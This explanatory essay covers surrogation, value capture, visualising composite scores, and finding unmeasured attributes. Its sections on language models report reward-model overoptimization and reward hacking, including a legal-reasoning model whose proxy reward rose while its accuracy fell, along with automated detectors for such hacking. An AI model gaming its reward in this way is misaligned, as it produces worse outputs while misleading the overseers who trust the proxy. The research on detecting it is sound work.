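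The fake accounts show a measure damaging its objective, but they are weaker evidence of surrogation, because employees under investigation most often blamed pressure to meet quotas. Someone who opens a fake account to keep a job can know that it does the customer no good.

Experiments can separate these possibilities better. Choi and colleagues ran two, comparing managers paid based on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers paid based on several. Surrogation was more common with the single measure.

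They based their prediction on *attribute substitution*, the theory by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. For example, an employee might judge whether customers are happy by checking whether the survey score went up. Harris and Tayler list three conditions for this substitution in the workplace: the goal is abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the employee accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously.

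*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) compared performance pay with fixed pay. Eighty online workers read a short business case and made decisions as its managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more. The company culture described in the case, controlling or flexible, made no significant difference, but with about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

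Performance pay also makes such results ambiguous, because a participant who earns more by raising a measure has a reason to raise it even without confusing it with the goal. The factory workers in Fujian who made more mistakes when paid for output may have known that quality mattered too.

The study *Surrogation* reports that the presence of a measure is enough to make managers treat it as the goal, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Its results also support the theory that this takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. Tying pay to a measure can make the problem worse, but it is not the only cause.

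In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to look for signs of this effort. Brain activity differed between thinking about measures and thinking about objectives much as it is known to differ between concrete and abstract words. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

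Black and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. But the association could also exist because people who already understand the difference take longer to weigh it. Making people wait does not reliably prevent the related problem of quantification fixation, since Chang and colleagues still found it in an experiment that imposed a ten-second delay to encourage careful thought.

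### What reduced surrogation

Experiments have found three things that help:

- **Paying on several measures.** Harris and Tayler suggest that this reminds people that no single measure captures the whole strategy. There may be a simpler reason too. Several measures usually cover more of the goal, so chasing them does less harm even if people still confuse them with it.
- **Choosing the strategy.** Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, they found no such benefit from deliberating about a strategy without choosing it.
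- **Freedom to adapt the measures.** *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on investment in new products, which varied whether the measurement system was flexible and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. As UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains, flexible here means that managers may modify the measures or add new ones as needs change.

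Choi and colleagues concluded in 2013 that taking part in the choice appears to be necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" can apply only to the kinds of involvement they compared, because their earlier experiments had reduced surrogation another way, by basing pay on several measures. Letting managers rewrite their measures is also risky outside the laboratory, because they may pick ones that make them look good.

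Harris and Tayler describe how Intermountain Healthcare, an American health system that Tayler advised, tried to avoid the problem. Most lower back pain goes away within a few weeks, so Intermountain wanted fewer unnecessary scans and operations. It began tracking whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending a scan or an operation. The danger was that doctors would make everyone wait, including patients who needed immediate treatment.

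Practising doctors helped to design the strategy, and Intermountain attached no pay to the measure. It also set the target at 80%, because waiting was the wrong decision for some patients. A target of 100% would have encouraged doctors to make those patients wait too, which was the mistake Intermountain feared. Harris and Tayler quote an Intermountain executive and a doctor who think this approach worked, but they don't compare these doctors with a group that had no part in the design.

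### Laboratory managers and real ones

The managers in Akinyele's study were workers from an online marketplace who had read a short case. Real managers know their organisation and may deal with its customers every day, so they may more easily notice when a survey score is misleading. But they also report the same figures every month, which could make the score seem more real to them than the goal.

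*Redesigning Teams and Incentives in a Merger* gives some reassurance that results from students can carry over to managers. It tested how pay and team changes affect performance, first with managers at a large pharmaceutical company and then with students, and the two groups differed in strategy rather than in substance. But the experiment didn't involve confusing a measure with a goal, so it cannot show that the surrogation results would hold for real managers.

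Chang and colleagues also found limited support for their results outside the laboratory. They used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit people to vote on which of two environmental charities should get $1,000. The charity with better finances got 48.3% of votes when people saw the finance scores as numbers and 35.6% when they saw the culture scores as numbers. The difference was about as large as in the other experiments, but only 236 of the planned 1,000 people took part, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

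The surrogation research therefore gives good reason to expect some surrogation wherever a measure stands in for an abstract goal, but it is not a good basis for predicting how many of a hospital's managers will treat the measure as the goal.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate how the person decides what to do. Nguyen's examples include step counts, likes on social media, citation rates, school rankings and grade point averages.

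Suppose someone takes up walking to relax and see friends. They buy a step counter, start turning down slow walks with a friend who has a bad knee, and eventually see any day below 10,000 steps as a failure. This could be surrogation, in which the walker still wants relaxation and company but mistakes the step count for them, or value capture, in which the walker has come to want the steps themselves.

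Nguyen thinks people are prone to overlooking what a score leaves out because a crisp value is easier to reason with and to defend to others. For example, "I did 12,000 steps" needs no explanation, whereas "it was a good walk" might.

He gives two main reasons to worry. The first is that the new goal can undermine what made the activity worthwhile. People may go on Twitter to understand each other and end up trying to go viral. The second is that adopting a ready-made metric can reduce our autonomy. Working out exactly what we value, and revising it as we learn from experience, is part of governing our own lives. Someone who adopts a ready-made metric hands this work to whoever designed it, and the metric doesn't adjust to their particular life.

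The definition of a dimension gap compares the score with what somebody actually wants, so value capture can close the gap without improving the measurement. If the walker now wants only steps, the step counter measures everything they want. To call this a loss, we have to judge it by something other than their current wants. Nguyen's first reason is based on the value of the activity, and his second on how the person came to have the new goal.

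Both reasons allow for exceptions. A runner who decides to care about a marathon time for a year is still governing their own life. An inactive person whose values about exercise were never well developed may become healthier and happier by trying to raise their step count. Nguyen's argument is most convincing when the person doesn't notice the change and it replaces something they would have wanted to keep.

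### The case for simple numbers

Simplification also has benefits that a richer description cannot easily match. Harris and Tayler, despite their warning, call metrics crucial because metrics give people a clear direction and coordinate their work. A patient can compare 200 hospitals by survival rating in a minute, but reading an inspector's essay on each would take far longer. A published rating also makes it harder for a minister to excuse a badly run hospital whose director is a friend.

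MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that critics of metrics let managers off too lightly. It compares blaming metrics for bad strategy to blaming speedometers for drunk driving, and says good leaders hold themselves accountable for the metrics they impose. It quotes the historian Jerry Z. Muller, a prominent critic of metrics, who says his target is "not metrics, but metric fixation".

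The speedometer is a poor comparison for most scores because it measures exactly what the speed limit restricts, whereas a survey score records only part of what a company wants for its customers. Few drivers confuse a speedometer reading with a safe journey, but the surrogation experiments suggest that managers do confuse scores with the goals behind them. The point about accountability is stronger, because somebody chose each metric and could have chosen another.

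Nguyen is concerned about doctors and patients taking a hospital's rating as their own account of good care. His argument does not require hospitals to stop publishing ratings. The disagreement depends on whether people can use a shared number in public while keeping their fuller values for their own decisions. Keeping the two separate takes effort if the mere presence of a measure can cause surrogation. But surrogation fell when people helped choose the strategy, so it is not inevitable.

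### Which study tests which error

| Work | What it examines | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Choices with both attributes in view | Too little weight |
| Choi and colleagues; *Surrogation*; *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* | Managers' tendency to treat a measure as the goal | Losing sight of the rest, or giving it too little weight |
| Akinyele | The same tendency under different pay | The same two, or simply earning more |
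| Nguyen | A philosophical argument with everyday examples | Ceasing to care |

Surrogation is hard to explain from managers' decisions alone, because different causes can lead to the same decision. A manager who has stopped thinking about customers might approve the same plan to raise a survey score as one who remembers them but finds the score easier to use. Akinyele explains surrogation by *inattentional blindness*, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another, like a driver who watches the traffic light and misses a pedestrian. But people who noticed the other information and gave it little weight could have made the same decisions.

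None of these experiments directly tests whether people know that an attribute is missing. To test this, researchers could ask people to list everything that matters to a decision, show them a fuller list, and count the items they agree they should have included. Testing for value capture would take much longer, because researchers would have to ask people what they care about before a score is introduced, ask again a year or two later, and then see whether their old concerns return once the score is gone.

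## Which charts show a reader what a score leaves out?

A chart can separately show the attributes that a score combines. It can show which attributes nobody measured only if its designer marks them, and most charts have no place to do so.

### Four ways to draw the three hospitals

The three hospitals from the earlier example all have a published score of 6. Suppose the ministry measured only survival and infection control. A careful table would still have columns for the other two attributes.

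| Hospital | Score | Survival | Infection control | Waiting time | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | Not measured | Not measured |
| B | 6 | 10 | 2 | Not measured | Not measured |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | Not measured | Not measured |

The table shows B's poor infection control and that A and C may not be equal, although it can't show which is better. Unmeasured values have to stay blank. Analysts often fill gaps with the average of the known values. If the ministry had measured dignity at A and B but not at C, this would give C a 6 instead of its real rating of 1.

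Tables get harder to read as they grow. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013), a paper on displaying rankings, describes reading numbers in a spreadsheet as demanding, tedious and prone to error. The other displays below assume that the ministry has now measured all four attributes.

**Side-by-side dot plots** have one panel per attribute, all on the same 0 to 10 scale, with one dot per hospital. B's infection control and C's waiting time and dignity stand out. But with 200 hospitals, a reader might see that 20 do poorly on infection control and 20 on dignity without knowing whether they are the same 20. Gratzl and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for bar charts. Giving each attribute its own baseline makes it easy to compare hospitals on that attribute, while grouping the bars by hospital makes it easy to compare one hospital's attributes.

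**Parallel coordinates** place the four scales side by side as vertical axes and join each hospital's ratings with a line. Hospital A is a flat line at 6. B starts at 10, drops to 2 and climbs back to 6. C is flat at 6 and then drops to 1. A reader can follow each hospital across the axes, but can lose track of which line is which where lines meet. On three attributes, hospitals rated (10, 6, 2) and (2, 6, 10) produce the same picture as hospitals rated (10, 6, 10) and (2, 6, 2). Colour solves this for a few hospitals, but not for 200. Software may also stretch each axis to fit the data, so that a trivial difference in survival looks as large as the difference between waiting a week and waiting a year.

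**Radar charts** arrange the scales like the spokes of a wheel and join a hospital's ratings into a closed shape. With four evenly spaced spokes, each neighbouring pair of ratings forms a right-angled triangle, so the area of the shape is

½(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₁) = ½(*r*₁ + *r*₃)(*r*₂ + *r*₄).

The area therefore depends on which attributes are neighbours, although the order of the spokes is arbitrary.

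| Hospital | Area in the original order | Area after swapping infection control and waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 72 |
| B | 64 | 72 |
| C | 24.5 | 12 |

In the original order, B looks worse than A. After the swap they look equally good, and C's shape shrinks by half, though no rating has changed. Area also exaggerates differences, because a hospital with a 3 for everything would have a quarter of A's area instead of half. A radar chart with only three of the four attributes still forms a closed shape, so it doesn't look incomplete.

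### Letting readers change the weights

Gratzl and colleagues designed their LineUp software for readers who want a ranking but may disagree with the weights behind it. It converts every attribute to a number between 0 and 1 and gives each one a column. The column's width is the attribute's weight, so a user can change the weight by dragging the column's edge. LineUp then re-sorts the rows, marking items that rose in green and items that fell in red. Users can also keep a copy of the old ranking, with lines connecting each item's old and new positions.

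By default, LineUp shows each item's total as a stacked bar. With equal weights for survival and infection control, A and C would each have 3 points from survival and 3 from infection control, while B would have 5 and 1. All three bars would be the same length, but a reader could see that B's high survival score makes up for its low infection-control score.

If survival has a weight of *w* and infection control has the rest, hospital B's score is 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*, while A's is always 6. They tie only when *w* is one half, so any other weighting separates them. No weighting separates A from C until the user adds waiting time or dignity to the score. Changing the weights can therefore reveal differences that the combined score hides, but only among the measures it includes.

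*LineUp* uses the 2012 QS World University Ranking as an example. The ranking gave academic reputation 40% of the weight, citations and the staff-to-student ratio 20% each, employer reputation 10%, and the shares of international staff and international students 5% each. An imagined applicant who cares about teaching and the arts removes citations and employer reputation, adds the score for arts and humanities, and compares the result with the official ranking. A user could also drag the columns until a favourite university came first.

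In stacked bars, only the first segment starts from a common line, so the others are hard to compare between rows. LineUp lets users align the bars on a different attribute or give every attribute its own starting line. It can also replace a missing value with an estimate, such as the mean, and it draws that segment with a dashed border.

Gratzl and colleagues tested LineUp on eight researchers and students, who completed most of the 12 tasks quickly and liked the software. None of them used another tool for comparison. An Excel expert and a Tableau expert had tried the tasks in their own software beforehand and found it difficult to explore the effects of changing weights. The study shows that people can use LineUp, but not that it helps them choose a better university.

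### Options that no other option beats

Plotting two attributes against each other avoids having to weight them. The designer marks each option unless another is better on one attribute and at least as good on the other. The marked options form the *Pareto frontier*. If only these two attributes matter, a reader can ignore the other options.

| Hospital | Survival | Infection control | On the frontier? |
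|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| E | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| F | 4 | 4 | No, E beats it on both |

Hospital E is on the frontier, but no weighted average ranks it first. B scores 2 + 8*w* and D scores 10 − 8*w*, so at least one of them always scores 6 or more, while E always scores 5. A patient who needs a hospital without a serious weakness may well prefer E. E is easy to find on the plot, but a user who drags LineUp's columns will never see it at the top.

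The plot still leaves out any attribute that is not on its axes. Hospitals A and C share the point (6, 6), although A is better if waiting time or dignity counts. Adding attributes fixes this but makes the frontier less useful, because more hospitals end up on it. If attributes varied independently across 200 hospitals, about 6 hospitals would be on the frontier for two attributes and about 39 for four. There would be fewer if the attributes tended to rise and fall together.

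### Plotting the proxy against the true value

The charts so far compare options at one moment. To see whether pursuing a score is doing harm, people can plot the score and the true value as two lines against optimisation pressure. If the score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall, the peak of the true value marks when to stop.

The standard version in language-model research comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed the true value at every level of optimisation pressure, but collecting that many human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a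 language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here expresses how far the chosen answers depart from what the model would normally produce. For best-of-*n* sampling,

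KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the change in the gold score closely follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This rises to a peak at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at *d* = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers generated (*n*) | KL divergence | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
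| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning can apply more optimisation pressure, and its curve follows *d*(α − β ln *d*) instead. It also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar gain, so plotting both methods against KL doesn't compare them fairly. Their curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. OpenAI reported in a post on the mathematics that, in tasks such as summarisation, it could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 with reinforcement learning before the true objective declined.

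As in Wentworth's argument, independent, normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded from the decline that a different kind of noise or another form of Goodhart's law must have contributed.

The "true" line in these charts is also a model's score. If that gold model rewards flattery, both lines can rise while the answers get worse. OpenAI's post acknowledges that even human preferences can miss what people care about, but sets the problem aside.

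### What later curves looked like

The rise and fall is common but not universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Discouraging long answers, which these methods tend to favour, did not solve the problem.

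*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) worked out when the true reward rises and then falls, and when it falls and then rises. Its analysis also allows for steady improvement and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which summarises that analysis, gives a simple example of a faulty proxy that does no harm. The proxy overstates every answer's value by the same amount, so it still ranks the answers correctly, and choosing the highest-scoring one is still the best policy.

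*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that accuracy among the best answers matters most, because strong optimisation selects those answers. In its analysis, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly gave near-optimal results under moderate optimisation pressure. A proxy that was wrong about the top answers seemed acceptable under light pressure, but its results collapsed as pressure increased. Average accuracy would be a poor way to choose between these two proxies.

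A model trained for legal reasoning shows an early decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the model's results at three early points in a 476-step training run.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The answers had also become about 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Someone who watched only the proxy would have thought the run was successful. The researchers also plotted the running correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which stayed near zero and often fell below it. A developer could use that line as a warning, but only if the answers can be checked.

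Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*).

More optimization pressure helps until the KL divergence *K* reaches about ln *M*, where *M* is the amount of data. Going further risks making results worse. Since ln 2 ≈ 0.7, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It describes the best achievable gain, so it levels off and does not show how far a badly chosen policy's performance could fall.

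Other researchers are trying to draw the curve before optimisation starts. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several human ratings of each answer to predict how a given proxy will perform under light optimisation. These studies all test models and formulas, and none tests whether developers who see such a curve stop training at a better point than those who don't.

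### Principal component analysis

An analyst with dozens of attributes can't plot every pair. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the analyst can then plot only those. For the three hospitals, with all four attributes measured, it works like this:

1. Subtract each attribute's average. Survival averages 7.33, so the survival ratings of A, B and C become −1.33, 2.67 and −1.33.
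2. Calculate how much each attribute varies and how each pair varies together. The variance is 5.33 for survival and for infection control, and 8.33 for waiting time and for dignity, a total of 27.33.
3. Find the weights whose weighted sum has the largest variance, requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. They are 0.38 for survival, −0.38 for infection control and 0.59 each for waiting time and dignity. This is the first component, and its variance is 20.98.
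4. Divide by the total. The first component keeps 20.98/27.33 ≈ 77% of the variance.
5. Search again among the directions at right angles to the first. The second component keeps the other 23%.

The weights are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues. The third component has zero variance because three points always lie on a plane. When attributes have different units, analysts usually also divide each one by its standard deviation. Otherwise a waiting time in minutes would count for far more than the same waiting time in hours.

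Hospital B scores 4.0 on the first component, A scores 1.0 and C scores −5.0. These scores don't rank the hospitals by quality, because the negative weight means that a hospital scores higher when its infection control is worse. PCA describes how hospitals differ and doesn't take into account what patients want.

Suppose the ministry had measured only survival and infection control. The ratings for A, B and C would then be (6, 6), (10, 2) and (6, 6), which lie on one line. A single component would keep 100% of the variance and show the trade-off at B, which the published average hides, but A and C would look identical. **PCA can find only dimensions that are already in the measurements**, so keeping a high share of the variance is not evidence that the measurements cover the objective.

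PCA ranks components by variance, which can differ from importance. A dangerous fault at one hospital in 200 adds little to the total variance, so an analyst who keeps only the largest components may discard it. PCA is also of limited use for charting data whose variance is spread over many components, as *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* notes, because most charts have only two or three axes.

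### A second component in AI benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 AI benchmarks into one number. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used PCA to analyze the scores behind it. The first component explained about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so the component works as a measure of general ability.

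The second component contrasted tasks in which a model acts as an agent with tasks involving vision and advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Two models could have the same index while one was better at using a computer and the other at mathematics.

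Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, and the second component was only borderline significant. Many scores were also missing. The analysis included models with at least eight scores and estimated the missing ones from the five most similar cases, which may have made the patterns look more regular than they are. The models at the two extremes date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not fit the pattern.

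The size of the first component also depends on which models are in the data. In a later analysis, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Even among current models, a strong correlation could arise because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. PCA gives roughly the same result in both cases. Epoch AI considers the existence of Claudiness weak evidence for the second explanation.

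Epoch AI also publishes a chart that partly reverses the aggregation. For each benchmark, the chart has a curve of the score expected at each value of the index, with actual results as dots. To see Claudiness, a reader has to look at how far each model's dots lie from the curves, because two models with the same index have the same expected scores.

### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists who study single cells face a much larger version of this problem, because they record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. They often reduce the data with PCA and then use t-SNE or UMAP to draw a flat map, in which each dot is a cell and similar cells should be close together.

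No flat map can preserve all the distances between four hospitals that each score 10 on a different attribute and 0 on the other three. Every pair is equally far apart, but four points on a page can't all be the same distance from each other. In the best arrangement, a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that these maps are distorted enough to be counterproductive for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. At 0.7, only about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. Among groups of cells that were about equally far apart in the original data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the map.

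They also wrote a program that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Changing an ordinary setting could make groups of cells merge, separate or appear to develop in a different direction.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that the measures dealt only with distance. They tested instead how well a cell's neighbours on the map predict its type. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and for a flat map made with PCA alone. t-SNE and UMAP often change a cell's exact neighbours, but the new ones usually belong to the same type. The cell types in these data came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured such maps, so Lause and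 colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and reached the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues were right that the elephant is a poor comparison if the question is which cell types are present. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. They disagree about whether biologists should use the maps to form hypotheses. The answer may depend on how reliably biologists then check those hypotheses in the full data.

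t-SNE and UMAP maps remain popular. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes PCA followed by UMAP as part of the field's de facto standard. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that shows users how a map distorts the data. The maps' axes also don't correspond to attributes, so a map might place hospital C far from A without showing the reader that they differ in waiting time and dignity.

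### Readers who never draw the chart

A chart can reveal a pattern only if someone draws it. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other showed a waving gorilla, in the tradition of Anscombe's data sets and the Datasaurus. Some students were given three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and were also asked what else they could conclude. The others were asked only what they could conclude from the data.

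| Group | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses to test | 5 of 19 (26%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| No hypothesis | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Students could answer the three questions without plotting anything, and many did. Students without a hypothesis were about 2.4 times as likely to find the gorilla. Yanai and Lercher write that they were almost five times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

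The evidence is modest because the study had only 33 students. *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, reanalysed the data and found that the results were about six times more likely if having a hypothesis made students miss the gorilla than if it made no difference. The ratio fell to three if the effect could go in either direction.

Critics also doubted that finding a gorilla resembles scientific discovery. *The data-hypothesis relationship* compares missing it to a meteorologist failing to notice a cloud shaped like a gorilla. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher defended the gorilla as a homage to the psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The criticism is fair about discovery, but the gorilla was still relevant because seeing it in the plot showed that the correlations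 the students had been asked to test were meaningless.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same chart. Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed 171 students an invented plot of wealth against happiness, with each age group in its own colour. The correlation was negative overall but positive within each age group, as in Simpson's paradox. Of the students who had expected a positive correlation, 35% concluded that there was one, compared with 13% of those who had expected a negative one. Colouring the groups did not ensure that readers noticed the reversal.

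### Averages without spread

Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, tested what happens when a chart shows group averages without the variation within each group. They showed online workers charts of outcomes such as income, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with different explanations for the gaps between groups. A "personal" explanation might be that people in one group work harder, and an "external" one that they work in more expensive restaurants, but the charts supported neither.

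| Chart that hid the spread or made it look small | Chart that showed the spread | Extra agreement with personal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | A dot for every person | 7.1 points |
| Dots for averages only | Range covering most people | 7.3 points |
| Dots for averages only | A dot for every person | 5.1 points (not significant) |
| Confidence interval | Range covering most people | 5.1 points |

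The last row compares two easily confused kinds of error bar. A *prediction interval* covers most individual outcomes, roughly the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. A *confidence interval* shows how precisely researchers know the mean, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With 300 people in a group, it is about 17 times narrower than the prediction interval. Readers who mistake the confidence interval for the range of outcomes will think nearly everyone in the group is alike.

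The effects are small, at about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and participants generally preferred external explanations whichever chart they saw. The comparison of intervals showed no clear sign that the chart affected personal explanations more than external ones. A fourth experiment found no difference between showing equal and unequal numbers of people in each group.

Holder and Xiong measured what people believed about a chart, and Yanai and Lercher measured what people noticed in data. Neither asked readers to choose between options, so their results are not evidence that better charts lead to better decisions. A direct test could show patients the same hospitals as a single score, a table with blank columns, or dot plots, and count how often they chose the hospital that best met their stated needs. Each version would have to present its attributes in the same form,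 because people give more weight to numbers than to bars. The test could also examine how readers interpret a blank column, since some may take "not measured" as a warning while others assume the hospital is average.

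## Can an unmeasured attribute be found, and does measuring more close the gap?

Nobody can find an omitted attribute by studying a score more closely, because the score doesn't depend on it. Finding one takes information from outside the score, such as a second measure, a fuller assessment or patients' complaints. Each of these sources also misses some attributes. Measuring the attribute once it has been found usually reduces the damage from pursuing the score, but it costs money, creates new targets and leaves people with more numbers to combine.

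### Comparing two measures

Two measures of the same objective can disagree about a case because they include different attributes, weight them differently or contain errors. An analyst can use the disagreements to look for something missing:

1. Choose a second measure that comes from a different source.
2. Put both measures on the same scale and sort the cases by the difference between them.
3. Read the files on the largest differences, and on a few cases where the measures agree.
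4. Ask what the cases with large differences have in common.

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example asks patients for an overall rating, and their answers happen to match the mean of all four attributes. All three hospitals have a published score of 6, but patients rate A and B at 6 and C at 3.5. Inspectors who visit C would soon notice the queues, but they would have no reason to visit B, where infection control is poor.

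The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. Here its weights are ¼ for survival and infection control and −¼ for waiting time and dignity. An attribute with the same weight in both measures has zero weight in the difference, so comparing the measures cannot reveal it. This includes any attribute that both measures leave out. Comparing Kentucky's two tests exposed exaggerated gains in reading and mathematics, but it could not have shown whether pupils had become less curious.

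Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated this kind of comparison for programs that learn from rewards. One of their six detectors tracks the correlation between the proxy reward and a "true" reward over 50 time steps, and raises an alarm when it falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. Together, the six detectors found 81.7% of the reward-hacking cases that experts had identified, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

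The "true" rewards were also measures, such as energy efficiency for simulated robots. Five experts proposed definitions of these rewards and rated them until they largely agreed. If all five overlooked an attribute, both rewards could rise while that attribute got worse.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit replaces the second measure with a costly assessment of a few cases. To find unlisted attributes, the assessors should form an overall judgement before seeing the score or the list, and write down their reasons. Someone else then checks which reasons the list already covers. If panels at several hospitals write that patients went home without understanding how to take their medicines, the ministry has found a fifth attribute, clear explanations.

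The sample has to be random because a ministry that visits only low-scoring hospitals will never find problems at high-scoring ones that the score doesn't measure. It can still visit more of the high scorers, where managers may have worked hardest to raise the score, as long as it records each hospital's chance of selection.

If a problem occurs in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance requires about 3/*p* cases.

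| Share of cases with the problem | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the assessors always recognise the problem. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about twice as many cases. They will also miss harm that appears later, such as patients who still cannot walk a year after surgery.

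Cost usually limits the sample. In Shihab and colleagues' study, experts labelled 2,156 of 15,247 training episodes because labelling them all would have been too expensive. The researchers counted each remaining episode as reward hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, since any kind of hacking the detectors miss would count as normal behaviour. They calculated the detectors' accuracy only from the expert-labelled episodes.

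### Searching for groups with many errors

*Slice discovery* is an automatic search for groups of cases, called slices, in which a system makes unusually many errors. It is a response to hidden stratification in medical imaging, and it can help when hospital records don't show the type of case in each image.

The algorithm turns each case into a list of numbers, often taken from the classifier's internal calculations, so that similar images have similar lists. It then groups cases with similar lists and calculates the error rate in each group. A doctor looks at examples from the worst groups and tries to name what they share. In the earlier example of collapsed lungs, classifier P missed 40% of cases without a chest drain and 5% of those with one. If the algorithm happened to separate the two kinds of image, a doctor might notice that the group with more misses had no drains, even if nobody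 had recorded which patients had them.

A search through many groups will also find false patterns. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate everywhere, and an algorithm divides the results into 100 random groups of 50 images. There is about a 92% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20% or more. Analysts therefore need to check whether any pattern they find holds on new images.

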